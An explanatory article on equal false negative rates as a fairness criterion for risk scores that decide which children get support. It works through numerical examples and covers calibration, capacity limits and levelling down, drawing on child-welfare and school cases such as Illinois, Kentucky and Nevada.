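# Equal false negative rates as a fairness test in decisions about support for children

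## Predicting which children need support, and counting those missed

Agencies that protect and support children usually have more children to consider than their caseworkers, places or money can cover. Many use a risk score to help decide which children get a visit, a service or a place on a programme. A risk score is a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a child needs support. Some children with high scores turn out not to need support, while others with low scores do. A false negative is a child who needed support but whom the agency passed over. One proposed fairness test requires that, among children in need, the share passed over is the same in every group, for instance among Black and white children, or among girls and boys. This test is called equal false negative rates or, among computer scientists, equal opportunity.

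Semaj Crosby was 17 months old when she died at her home in Joliet Township, Illinois, in April 2017. The state's Department of Children and Family Services had carried out at least ten abuse investigations, and the family was on a care plan. The department had a contract for a programme called Rapid Safety Feedback, which scored children after an abuse allegation for their risk of death or serious injury within two years. Semaj did not get a high-risk score, according to Chicago Tribune reporting quoted in Capitol Fax's *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (2017). More than 4,100 other children scored 90 percent or higher, and 369 scored 100 percent.

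The programme also missed a second toddler, Itachi Boyle. Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not 'Predicting Much'* reports that Tribune journalists found data entry errors in both files, and no information in either on the siblings' welfare or on pending investigations into adults in the home. Eckerd Connects, the non-profit that supplied the scores, stood by its model and blamed the department's faulty data. The department's director dropped the contract because the technology "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017). The two deaths are evidence of failure in those cases, but calculating a false negative rate requires the number of all scored children who came to serious harm and the number of those whose scores were low.

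### Where agencies make these decisions

The best-known use is screening calls to a child protection hotline. Teachers, neighbours, doctors and relatives call to report a suspicion, and staff either pass the report on for investigation or "screen it out". In Allegheny County, around Pittsburgh, dispatchers take more than 10,000 such calls a year, and PBS's *Can big data save these children* described a plan to give a team a risk score to consider as soon as each call came in. Oregon Child Welfare (2019) said its own screening tool estimates whether a report will lead to the child's removal from home if staff investigate it, and whether it will lead to a later investigation if they screen it out.

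Children can be missed at this stage even without a statistical model. Kentucky's hotline staff use a structured assessment tool, with one part for screening reports and another for setting how urgently to respond (Kentucky DCBS, *C2.3 Acceptance Criteria*). Ladd's *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they’re at risk* (2026) found that the state screens out about half of all reports, and that dozens of children with an earlier screened-out report die or nearly die every year. One of these children was an eight-year-old in Louisville who weighed 22 pounds when first responders reached her in November 2023. The state had screened out a report a year before from someone worried about her infections and how rarely she was bathed (Ladd, *Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl*, 2026). The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment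 Claims In Kentucky* lists a failure to link repeated reports about the same child among the common critiques of the intake process.

Early help is support that a local authority offers a family before anyone calls the hotline, in the hope that no one will need to. It can include home visits, parenting support or a regular caseworker, and is usually voluntary. In early help, a score ranks families the authority already knows through other services.

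Agencies also decide how much support to give when a child goes home from foster care. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) is about a classifier for this decision. The classifier uses administrative records to estimate whether a child's return to the family will succeed, with separate thresholds for low, average and high risk.

Schools and colleges keep early warning lists of pupils who may fail or drop out, and Nevada has tied state money to its list. According to *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*, a 2024 New York Times article reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, the state used to treat every low-income pupil as at risk. It then adopted a "grad score" from 50 to 150, on which a low number means a high risk of not finishing school, and paid schools for the pupils in the bottom 20%. The count of at-risk pupils fell from more than 270,000 to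 fewer than 65,000, while the money for each one rose from $303 to about $2,900. WestEd's *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (2025) found considerable overlap with older measures of need. Pupils in foster care, pupils with individual education plans and pupils learning English were all more likely than others to be on the list. But the list included no pupils from one school in Henderson that had more than 250 low-income pupils and about a dozen homeless ones.

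Whether those dozen homeless pupils are false negatives depends on what the support is for. The grad score estimates the chance of finishing school, so by that standard a homeless pupil who graduates was never in need, however much help the pupil could have used. A false negative can be defined only relative to an outcome, so the definitions start with one.

### Scores, thresholds and the four possible results

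Let Y = 1 for a child in need, meaning a child who has the outcome that support exists to prevent, such as later maltreatment or school failure, and Y = 0 for any other child. Agencies cannot observe need directly, so they use a recorded outcome as a proxy for it, such as a removal from home or a repeat report. Let D = 1 if the agency flags the child, meaning it offers support or looks further into the case, and D = 0 otherwise.

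The threshold is the score at or above which the agency flags a child. An agency can fix the threshold in advance or let it depend on capacity, which is the number of children for whom there is a place or a caseworker. If there are 400 places, staff go through the children from the highest score down until the places run out, and the threshold is the score of the last child to get one. Nevada's bottom 20% cutoff likewise sets how many pupils qualify rather than how high their risk must be. The base rate is the share of a group's children who are in need, and it can differ a good deal between groups.

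A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, of the children given score s, a share s are in need:

P(Y = 1 | score = s, group) = s, for every score and every group.

A calibrated score of 0.4 means that 40 in 100 children with that score will have the predicted outcome, whichever group they belong to. Had the Illinois scores been calibrated probabilities, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children at 90 percent or above would have died or suffered serious injury within two years. The vendor later acknowledged that its probability language was "confusing", according to the Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Annual Report 2018* (2018).

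Once a threshold is set, every child falls into one of four categories. A child in need is a true positive (TP) if the agency flags them and a false negative (FN) if it does not. A child not in need is a false positive (FP) if flagged and a true negative (TN) if not. The usual measures are all ratios of the number of children in these categories.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | among all children in the group, the share in need | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) |
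| False negative rate | among children in need, the share not flagged | FN / (TP + FN) |
| False positive rate | among children not in need, the share flagged | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | among flagged children, the share in need | TP / (TP + FP) |
| False omission rate | among children not flagged, the share in need | FN / (FN + TN) |
| Accuracy | among all children, the share whom the rule classifies correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) |

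The false negative rate and the false omission rate are easy to confuse because both have the number of missed children as the numerator. The false negative rate divides that number by the number of children who turned out to need support, while the false omission rate divides it by the number of children the agency left alone. A parent whose child came to harm has reason to care about the false negative rate, but a manager who wants to know how safe it is to close the files below the threshold needs the false omission rate.

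### A worked example

In this example, two groups have 1,000 children each, and a score with only three values is calibrated in both groups. The number of children in need at each score is therefore the score times the number of children who have it. For example, 300 children in group A have a score of 0.4, so 120 of them are in need.

| Score | Group A: children | Group A: in need | Group B: children | Group B: in need |
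|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 800 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 120 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 240 | 100 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 200 |

The base rate of need is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. Children with low scores can still need support, as 120 of the 600 children in need have a score of 0.1.

Suppose the agency has 400 places and, under Rule 1, gives them to the children with the highest scores. The children who score 0.8 fill the places exactly, 300 from group A and 100 from group B, so the threshold is 0.8 for everyone.

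| Rule 1 | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| In need and reached (TP) | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| In need and missed (FN) | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| Not in need but flagged (FP) | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not in need and not flagged (TN) | 540 | 780 | 1,320 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 60% | 46.7% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 80% |
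| False omission rate | 22.9% | 13.3% | 17.5% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 86% | 82% |

Rule 1 treats children with the same score the same way, and a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups. But a child in need has a 40% chance of going without support in group A and a 60% chance in group B, because a larger share of the children in need in group B have low scores.

The same table could also support an argument that Rule 1 is harder on group A. The rule misses more children in group A (160 against 120), a child whom the agency leaves alone is more likely to be in need there (22.9% against 13.3%), and accuracy is lower (78% against 86%). Accuracy is higher in group B largely because most of its children are not in need and the rule rightly leaves nearly all of those alone, which does not help the 120 whom it misses. Calling Rule 1 unfair to group B depends on deciding that the false negative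 rate is the figure that matters.

### The test and its origin

Equal false negative rates is the requirement that

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, group) is the same in all groups.

Rule 1 fails the test because its false negative rates are 40% in one group and 60% in the other. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion under the name equal opportunity, and defined it as an equal chance of a positive decision among people with Y = 1. That chance is the true positive rate, or recall, so the test is also called equal recall. The true positive rate and the false negative rate add up to 100%, so if one is equal across groups, the other is too. In the example, the true positive rates are 60% and 40%.

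Hardt and colleagues also defined a stricter test, equalised odds, also called error rate balance. It requires the decision to be independent of group among children with the same Y. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that false negative rates and false positive rates are the same in every group. Rule 1 fails both conditions, as its false negative rates differ and its false positive rates are 10% and 2.5%. Equal opportunity drops the condition on false positives, so they expected it to reduce usefulness less.

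They proposed their tests as a replacement for demographic parity, which requires the agency to flag the same share of every group. When base rates differ, demographic parity can rule out even perfect predictions. Suppose the agency had 600 places and could foresee perfectly which children were in need. It would flag 400 children in group A and 200 in group B and miss nobody, but it would violate demographic parity. Equal false negative rates allows this outcome because both rates are zero. Demographic parity also permits the agency to choose carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the percentages match, which looks plainly unfair.

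Another advantage is that the test needs very little data. Hardt and colleagues call it "oblivious" because it depends only on the outcome, the group and the decision. An auditor with those three columns can apply it without seeing the model, which matters where a vendor keeps the model secret, as in Illinois and Nevada. However, Hardt and colleagues also prove that two situations with different causes, which people might judge quite differently, can produce identical statistics, so no oblivious test can tell them apart.

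Their examples of Y = 1 were good outcomes, such as repaying a loan, getting into college, or winning a promotion. Equal opportunity meant that people who would repay should have the same chance of getting the loan, whatever their group. In decisions about support for children, Y = 1 is a misfortune, and the flag is supposed to be the good thing. *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (2023) applies equal opportunity to this setting, with a formula that sets the chance of a negative prediction among children with the outcome equal across groups. The mathematics is unchanged, but the moral argument holds only if families would want the flag. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) makes a similar distinction. It says equal opportunity suits hiring and admissions, where a person who is missed loses something they deserved, while decisions such as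 firing call for attention to false positives.

### Which outcome counts as positive

Studies of these systems differ in what they call "positive", so readers have to check the definition in each one. In the usage above, the positive class is the child in need. Some studies instead make the good outcome positive, so a missed child appears as a false positive. This difference can reverse a finding. In *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) complain of inconsistent terminology across the whole field.

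McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, study early warning lists at a college in Ontario. Their model predicts success, so a false positive is a struggling student who never reaches an adviser's list, and a false negative is a student who is doing well and takes up a scarce appointment. For one measure, which summarises how well the scores rank students, they reverse the scores so that the student at risk becomes the positive case. Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Early Dropout*, study much the same problem at a university but treat dropout as the positive case in all their error rates, so a false negative is a student who drops out and whom the model did not flag as at risk.

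The meaning of "equal opportunity" also depends on which outcome is called positive. If success is the positive class, the formula of Hardt and colleagues compares students who go on to succeed, and requires that they have the same chance of staying off the list in every group. In the worked example, the test would compare 10% with 2.5% and leave out the 40% and the 60%. A college could therefore pass while its advisers overlooked struggling students in one group far more often than in another.

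The safest check is to find the denominator, the group of people the rate is a share of. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025), which deals with former prisoners, reports that Black people have a higher false negative rate than white people under all four of its models. But its formula counts people who did not return to prison although the model predicted that they would. Because the formula codes a return to prison as the positive class, this is a false positive rate. It would be a false negative rate only if staying out of prison were the positive outcome, as repaying the loan is in the example of Hardt and colleagues. A reader who relied on the name would conclude that the models miss a larger share of the Black people who return to prison, when in fact the paper found that the models wrongly flag a larger share of those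 who do not.

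## What equal false negative rates cost in accuracy and in children reached

Rule 1 missed 40% of the children in need in group A and 60% in group B. If the agency fills exactly 400 places, it can equalize these rates only by moving places from group A to group B. The children who lose a place score 0.8 and those who gain one score 0.4, so the agency reaches fewer children in need overall. The size of the loss depends on the number of places and on which children are next in line for them.

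### Why one threshold reaches the most children in need

If the scores are calibrated, the number of children in need whom an agency can expect to reach is the sum of the scores of the children it flags. Replacing a flagged child with a higher-scoring child who was left out raises that sum without using another place. For example, replacing a child who scores 0.4 with one who scores 0.8 adds 0.4. The agency can therefore expect to reach the most children in need with a given number of places by flagging the highest-scoring children, which means applying one threshold to everybody.

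Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove this for decisions about which defendants to hold in jail before trial. They define the value of a decision rule as

E[Y·D] − c·E[D],

where E[Y·D] is the share of all people who are flagged and have the outcome, E[D] is the share flagged, and c is the cost of one flag, counted in units of the benefit of one correct flag. Flagging a person with score p is worth p − c on average, so the best rule flags everyone whose score is at least c, whatever their group. They also show that an authority that fixes the number of flags in advance ends up with the same kind of rule, because each number of flags corresponds to some value of c. The result therefore covers an agency with 400 places.

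The scores have to be good, and calibration alone does not ensure that. Suppose the agency had no useful records on group B and gave each of the group's 1,000 children the group's average score of 0.2. The scores would still be calibrated, but the agency would give all 400 places to group A (300 children at 0.8 and 100 at 0.4) and reach 280 children in need, none of them in group B. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) lists as a key condition of the result that the score be close to the true probability of the outcome given what the agency knows about the person.

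The threshold also expresses how bad a missed child is compared with a needless flag. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive it from the costs and benefits of all four possible results. If only the two errors carry a cost, their formula reduces to

threshold = cost of a needless flag / (cost of a needless flag + cost of a missed child).

An agency that thinks the two errors are equally bad should flag children who score 0.5 or more. This threshold also maximises accuracy, which counts every error the same. If missing a child in need is four times as bad as flagging a child who is not, the threshold is 0.2, and if it is nine times as bad, 0.1. An agency with a threshold of 0.1 is willing to flag ten children at that score to reach one who is in need.

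In the worked example, an agency that considered a missed child four times as bad as a needless flag would want to flag all 800 children who score 0.4 or 0.8, but it has only 400 places. Rule 1 leaves out the children at 0.4. An agency free to choose how many children to flag would do that only if it considered a missed child less than one and a half times as bad as a needless flag, and probably few caseworkers would accept that ratio. The threshold of 0.8 comes from the budget. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, found the same pattern on three datasets. They gave weights to missed cases, needless flags and the gap between groups, calculated the best single threshold, and raised it whenever it would have produced more flags than capacity allowed. Capacity determined the final threshold in over 80% of the configurations they tried.

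When there are places for every child above the cost-based threshold, that threshold is best for each group separately as well as for all children together. This no longer holds when the number of places is fixed, because a place given to one group cannot go to the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that policymakers might then decide to prioritize the well-being of certain groups.

### Why the group with less need usually has the higher rate

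A group's false negative rate is the share of its children in need who score below the threshold. Under Rule 1, that share is larger in group B. The average of a group's calibrated scores equals its base rate, so a group with a lower base rate has lower scores on average, and a larger share of its children in need usually score below any common threshold.

This tendency does not always hold. If 250 children in a third group scored 0.8 and the other 750 scored 0, the base rate would be 20%, as in group B, and Rule 1 would miss nobody. The false negative rate depends on the spread of the scores as well as their average, and the spread depends on how much information the records contain about each child. Two groups with identical base rates can have very different false negative rates if the agency holds detailed files on one and thin files on the other.

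The group with the lower base rate usually has the higher false negative rate, so to equalise the rates the agency has to accept lower scores in that group. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes the corresponding point about equal false positive rates, using the example of a government that pays a benefit to people at high risk of rearrest. If the false positive rates had to match, Black defendants, who have the higher base rate in the data under discussion, would need a much higher score to get the money. Equal false negative rates can have the same awkward effect on support for children, since the group with more need has to score higher to get it.

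### Equal rates with 400 places

Under Rule 2 the agency still has 400 places but must miss the same share of children in need in both groups. For any given share, it uses the fewest places by flagging the highest-scoring children in each group first. The lowest share it can miss in both groups is 50%. In group A, it flags 250 of the 300 children who score 0.8. In group B, it flags all 100 children who score 0.8 and 50 of the 100 who score 0.4. It must choose among children with the same score by lot or by some other means unrelated to need.

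| Rule 2 | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| In need and reached (TP) | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| In need and missed (FN) | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Not in need but flagged (FP) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Not in need and not flagged (TN) | 550 | 750 | 1,300 |
| False negative rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 85% | 80% |

With equal false negative rates, the agency reaches 300 children in need instead of 320, and accuracy falls from 82% to 80%. Fifty places move from group A, where 40% of children are in need, to group B, where 20% are. In group A, 40 of those places went to children in need, compared with 20 in group B, so a child who loses a place is twice as likely to be in need as a child who gains one. The agency reaches more children in need in group B, but accuracy there still falls from 86% to 85% because 30 of the 50 extra places go to children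 who turn out not to be in need.

### Equal rates with more places, or fewer

Now suppose the agency has 500 places. Under Rule 3 it gives 300 to group A, all to children who score 0.8, and 200 to group B, enough for every child in that group who scores 0.8 or 0.4. It reaches 240 of the 400 children in need in group A and 120 of the 200 in group B. The false negative rate is 40% in both groups, and the agency reaches 360 children in need in total.

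An agency that used the score alone would also reach 360 children in need. It would flag the 400 children who score 0.8, of whom 320 are in need, and have 100 places left for the 400 who score 0.4. Whichever 100 of these 400 it picks, it can expect 40 to be in need. If it chose at random, it would flag about 75 from group A and 25 from group B, and the false negative rates would be 32.5% and 55%. Giving all 100 places to children in group B would close that gap and still reach an expected 360.

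The same calculation for other numbers of places gives a cost that rises and falls.

| Places | Children in need reached by score alone | Reached with equal rates | Difference | Equal false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 240 | 0 | 60% |
| 400 | 320 | 300 | 20 | 50% |
| 500 | 360 | 360 | 0 | 40% |
| 800 | 480 | 420 | 60 | 30% |

With 300 places, everyone in contention scores 0.8, so the total is the same whichever group gets the places. With 800, the agency could flag everyone at 0.4 and above, but to equalise the rates it has to pass over 200 children in group A who score 0.4 and flag 200 in group B who score 0.1. Real scores take many more than three values, so exact ties are rare and equalising the rates usually lowers the total at least slightly. The reduction is small when the children who lose a place score about the same as the children who gain one, and large when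 they score much higher.

### How large the cost is in practice

Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied a related constraint, equal false positive rates, using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They held the share of defendants detained at 30% and compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for Black and white defendants that equalized false positive rates. They estimated that under the separate thresholds, released defendants would commit 7% more violent crime, and 14% of the people in detention would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. The nearest equivalent in the worked example is the rise of about 7% in missed children under Rule 2, from 280 to 300.

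The best-known evidence on the other side comes from benefit programmes. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, followed up an earlier project on keeping people out of jail in Los Angeles, where equalising recall had cost very little. They looked at four more settings, each with a fixed number of places:

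- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going back to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- help for the 10,000 pupils most likely to drop out in the state of San Salvador, El Salvador
- advice for 1,000 school projects at risk of failing to raise their money on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose

In each setting, the researchers trained many models and chose group-specific thresholds that equalised recall on one cohort without changing the number of people selected. They then applied those thresholds to a later cohort, as an agency would have to. Before the adjustment, recall was 50% higher for white people than for others in the Kansas programme, and in El Salvador the gap between pupils who were old for their grade and the rest was as much as 250%. The adjustment removed most of the difference. Precision changed by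 no more than one percentage point in any setting, and the changes were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

When the length of the list is fixed, precision determines how many people in need are on it, so a fall of one point means one fewer for every 100 places. Under Rule 2, precision falls from 80% to 75%, which is five times the largest change that Rodolfa and colleagues saw. Even one point means 100 fewer pupils in need on a list of 10,000, and finding no significant difference over a few cohorts does not prove there is none. But the change stayed within one point in four quite different programmes, and in Kansas it also did so when the researchers varied the length of the list. I expect many small, well-targeted programmes to lose no more than about one point of precision.

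Rodolfa and colleagues suggest an explanation for the small losses that fits the table above. A short list has a high score threshold, and many people just above and just below it are in need, so swapping some for others loses little. They expect more difficulty where an agency has more places and so works further down the scores, and where the records predict much less well for one group than for another.

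Decisions about children often meet both conditions. The El Salvador list covered about 3% of pupils, whereas Nevada's covers 20%, and Kentucky's hotline staff pass on about half of all reports. Files also tend to contain more information about families who already use public services. Jail bookings, school enrolment and donations are recorded whether or not anyone flags the case, but much abuse is discovered only if someone investigates. Oregon's child welfare agency did measure a loss of accuracy when it corrected its screening tool.

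Equalising false negative rates can sharply reduce the number of children reached when an agency has better information about some children than others. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that the "price of equal opportunity", which compares the number of people in need reached with and without the constraint, has no upper bound when places are strictly limited. In a made-up example, two schools each have 1,000 pupils, 100 of them in need, and there are 100 places to share. The first school has perfect records, so its 100 pupils in need score 1 and the rest score 0. The second has no useful records, so every pupil scores 0.1. Allocating by score alone gives all 100 places to the first school and reaches 100 pupils in need. To equalise the false negative rates, the agency must give about 91 places to the second school, reaching about 9 pupils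 in need, and 9 places to the first, reaching 9. The total falls from 100 to about 18, and it would fall further if need were rarer.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) question how accuracy is measured. They reanalysed the Broward County data, in which a prediction counts as accurate if it matches rearrest records. If the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a fairness constraint that seems to make predictions worse may bring them closer to who actually offends. They conclude that fairness constraints need not make predictions of actual offending less accurate, and report equivalent results for mortgage loans.

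The argument also applies to child support wherever the recorded outcome depends on who gets reported. Suppose professionals report families in group A more readily, so that only 60% of its children who score 0.8 are actually in need. Moving 50 places under Rule 2 would then leave 30 children in need in group A without support instead of 40, and the total number of children in need reached would fall by 10 instead of 20. But an agency cannot know this without a measure of need that is independent of the reports, and the same bias would distort the false negative rates it was trying to equalise. Child support also differs from bail in who is harmed by errors. A missed child bears most of the harm, whereas in a bail decision the person flagged loses their liberty and a miss may harm somebody else.

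### Levelling down

The test requires false negative rates to be equal across groups but does not specify what the common rate should be. An agency that flags nobody passes the test, because it misses 100% of the children in need in every group. In a less extreme case, the agency in the worked example could start from Rule 1, take 100 places away from group A and leave them empty. It would then miss 60% of the children in need in both groups. Group B would be no better off, and 80 children in need in group A would lose their support.

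This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making one group worse off and no group better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common methods for making models fair often do this without anyone noticing. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients. The developers can first label more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some needless scans. If a gap remains when they decide that any more needless scans would be too many, they can still close it by labelling some white patients as low risk. This helps no Black patient and leaves some white patients with cancer undiagnosed.

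Such steps arise because the usual methods look for the most accurate model that satisfies the equality condition. Accuracy falls least when the method changes the cases the model is least sure about. Every group has such cases, so the method raises recall in one group and lowers it in another. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both closed gaps partly by lowering the figures for the better-off group. Developers can easily overlook this because fairness reports tend to give the gap between groups but not the rate for each. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a cruder way to get the same result. In the Broward County data, they made the scores of Black defendants less informative by averaging low-risk and high-risk people. The false positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal only when the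 scores for Black defendants were barely better than chance.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept a loss to one group only where it is necessary to improve another group's position. By that standard, Rule 2 is acceptable but leaving places empty is not. They also think the case for taking from an advantaged group is stronger when a good is scarce and one person's share comes out of another's, as with funding for college sports, than when one group can have the good without depriving another, as with accurate diagnosis. Places on a support programme are scarce like sports funding. But the argument of Mittelstadt and colleagues concerns unjustified advantages, and it is hard to see group A, which has twice as much need, as advantaged merely because its need is easier to detect.

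### Alternatives to strict equality

An agency that worries about the 60% in group B has several options short of Rule 2. The figures below are for 400 places.

| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B | Children in need reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (Rule 1) | 300 | 100 | 40% | 60% | 320 |
| Gap of at most 10 points, or no rate above 55% | 275 | 125 | 45% | 55% | 310 |
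| Equal rates, or lowest possible rate for the worst group (Rule 2) | 250 | 150 | 50% | 50% | 300 |
| Levelling down, with 100 places empty | 200 | 100 | 60% | 60% | 240 |

A tolerance band allows false negative rates to differ by up to a set amount. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes minimising a weighted sum of the two kinds of error while keeping false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other, for example 5 percent. They argue that this makes solutions easier to find and can raise accuracy. A band also makes sense for small groups. If a group has only 20 children in need, missing one more or one fewer changes its false negative rate by five percentage points, so exact equality would mean adjusting decisions in response to chance variation.

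A ceiling on each group's false negative rate gives the same result as the band in the table, but an agency cannot meet it by levelling down, because withdrawing places from group A does not lower group B's rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend this type of constraint, which they call a minimum rate constraint and express as a floor on recall. A ceiling also sets a minimum number of places. In the worked example, the agency needs at least 400 to keep both rates at or below 50%, 500 for 40%, and 800 for 30%.

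When the number of places is fixed, minimising the worst group's false negative rate gives the same result as Rule 2, because the agency keeps moving places to group B until group A's rate is just as high. The two approaches differ when one group's rate can fall without raising the other's. Strict equality would then forbid the improvement, but an agency minimising the worst group's rate would have no reason to do so.

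Another approach is to decide how much narrowing the gap is worth. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi that someone who cares about both accuracy and fairness should add up the weighted values they place on each. The theorem does not determine the weights, which remain a moral choice. Between Rule 1 and Rule 2 in the worked example, the agency reaches one fewer child for each percentage point by which it narrows the gap. If it values a point less than reaching one child, it should stay with Rule 1, and if it values a point more, it should go all the way to Rule 2. It would stop in between only if it placed more value on each point when the gap was wide than when it was narrow, which Kinney's approach permits.

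The agency could instead give extra weight to helping the worst off. Moving a place from a child in group A who scores 0.8 to a child in group B who scores 0.4 is worthwhile only if reaching a child in need in group B counts for more than twice as much as reaching one in group A. Stating the weight makes the agency less likely to make that choice by accident. The agency would also have to decide who the worst off are. If it gave the extra weight to the group with more need, it would leave Rule 1 as it is.

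Bachmat and Livni Navon suggest an "achievable" version of equal opportunity. For each group, the agency divides the number of children in need it reaches by the number it would reach if that group had all the places, and it equalises this fraction across groups. With two groups, the agency is then sure to reach at least half as many children in need as it would by score alone. In the two-school case, each school would get 50 places and the agency would reach 55 pupils instead of 18. In the worked example, the rule is the same as Rule 2, because with all 400 places the agency could reach 280 children in need in group A or 140 in group B, the same two-to-one ratio as the number of children in need.

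All these rules take the number of places and the children's scores as fixed, but an agency may be able to change either. Suppose it collects better information on the 100 children in group B who score 0.4, and finds that 50 should score 0.8 and 50 should score 0. It could then fill all 400 places with children who score 0.8, about 267 from group A and 133 from group B. It would reach 320 children in need, as many as under Rule 1, and miss about 47% of those in need in each group. Alternatively, it could keep its current scores and pay for 100 more places, as in Rule 3, which reaches 360 children in need and misses 40% in each group.

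Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, studies this choice in general using the prediction-access ratio, which compares the welfare gain from a small expansion of access with the gain from a small improvement in prediction. In one of his models, when a programme reaches only a small part of the population, expanding access can do more good than improving prediction, whatever the quality of the existing predictions. His bounds apply when there are fewer places than people who would benefit, as in the worked example, where 400 places serve 600 children in need. They leave out what each improvement costs, which he assumes officials in each field already know. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) extends the comparison to programmes that try to find the people in greatest need, which is closer to what a children's agency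 does. For an agency with a gap in its false negative rates, the practical question is whether the money for a new or adjusted model would pay for enough caseworkers to reach the next children in line.

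## Equal false negative rates and calibrated risk scores

When an agency equalises false negative rates by moving places between groups, every child keeps the same score, but the share of flagged children who are in need is no longer the same in each group. Under Rule 3, which has 500 places and misses 40% of the children in need in each group, 80% of the flagged children in group A are in need, but only 60% of those in group B. Several theorems show that some difference of this kind is unavoidable when base rates differ. They do not prove that calibrated scores are incompatible with equal false negative rates, though people often read them that way.

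### Why agencies want calibrated scores

Suppose that 80 in 100 children in group A who score 0.8 are in need, but only 50 in 100 in group B. A caseworker who noticed this would start to discount high scores in group B, and on average would be right to. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) argues for calibration within groups because, if a score means different things in different groups, its users have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about judges, who would have a reason to consider a defendant's race when reading such a score. It adds that calibration doesn't prevent all misuse, since a biased reader may still treat identical scores differently.

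*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes calibration as a routine result of ordinary training, whereas developers must deliberately enforce equal error rates. But scores can become miscalibrated when the rate of need changes. If need in group B rose from 20% to 30% and the group's scores still averaged 0.2, they would understate its risk until the agency recalibrated them.

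### An identity that links precision to the error rates

The theorems grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims were correct and that the equal reliability made differences in the error rates inevitable.

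Her argument needs only the four categories of children from the worked example. In a group of N children with base rate p, the number of false positives is FPR × (1 − p) × N, and the number of true positives is (1 − FNR) × p × N. Precision (PPV) is the share of flags that are right, so the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

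FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This holds for any yes-or-no decision, including one a hotline worker makes without a model. Rule 3 is a good check because both of its error rates match across groups.

| Rule 3 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 | 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 | 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |

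Group B's lower base rate reduces the product, and its less reliable flags raise it by the same factor. If 80% of flags in group B were correct, as in group A, and the false negative rate stayed at 40%, group B's false positive rate would have to be 3.75%. Two groups with different base rates can share any two of precision, false negative rate and false positive rate, but they can share all three only if every flag is correct or the agency flags no child in need.

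Chouldechova used Florida data on 6,150 defendants, in which the recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Because these rates differed, the error rates also had to differ at every cutoff where a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. The gaps in error rates were substantial both at the cutoff ProPublica had used and at the higher one its critics preferred.

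### The theorem about scores

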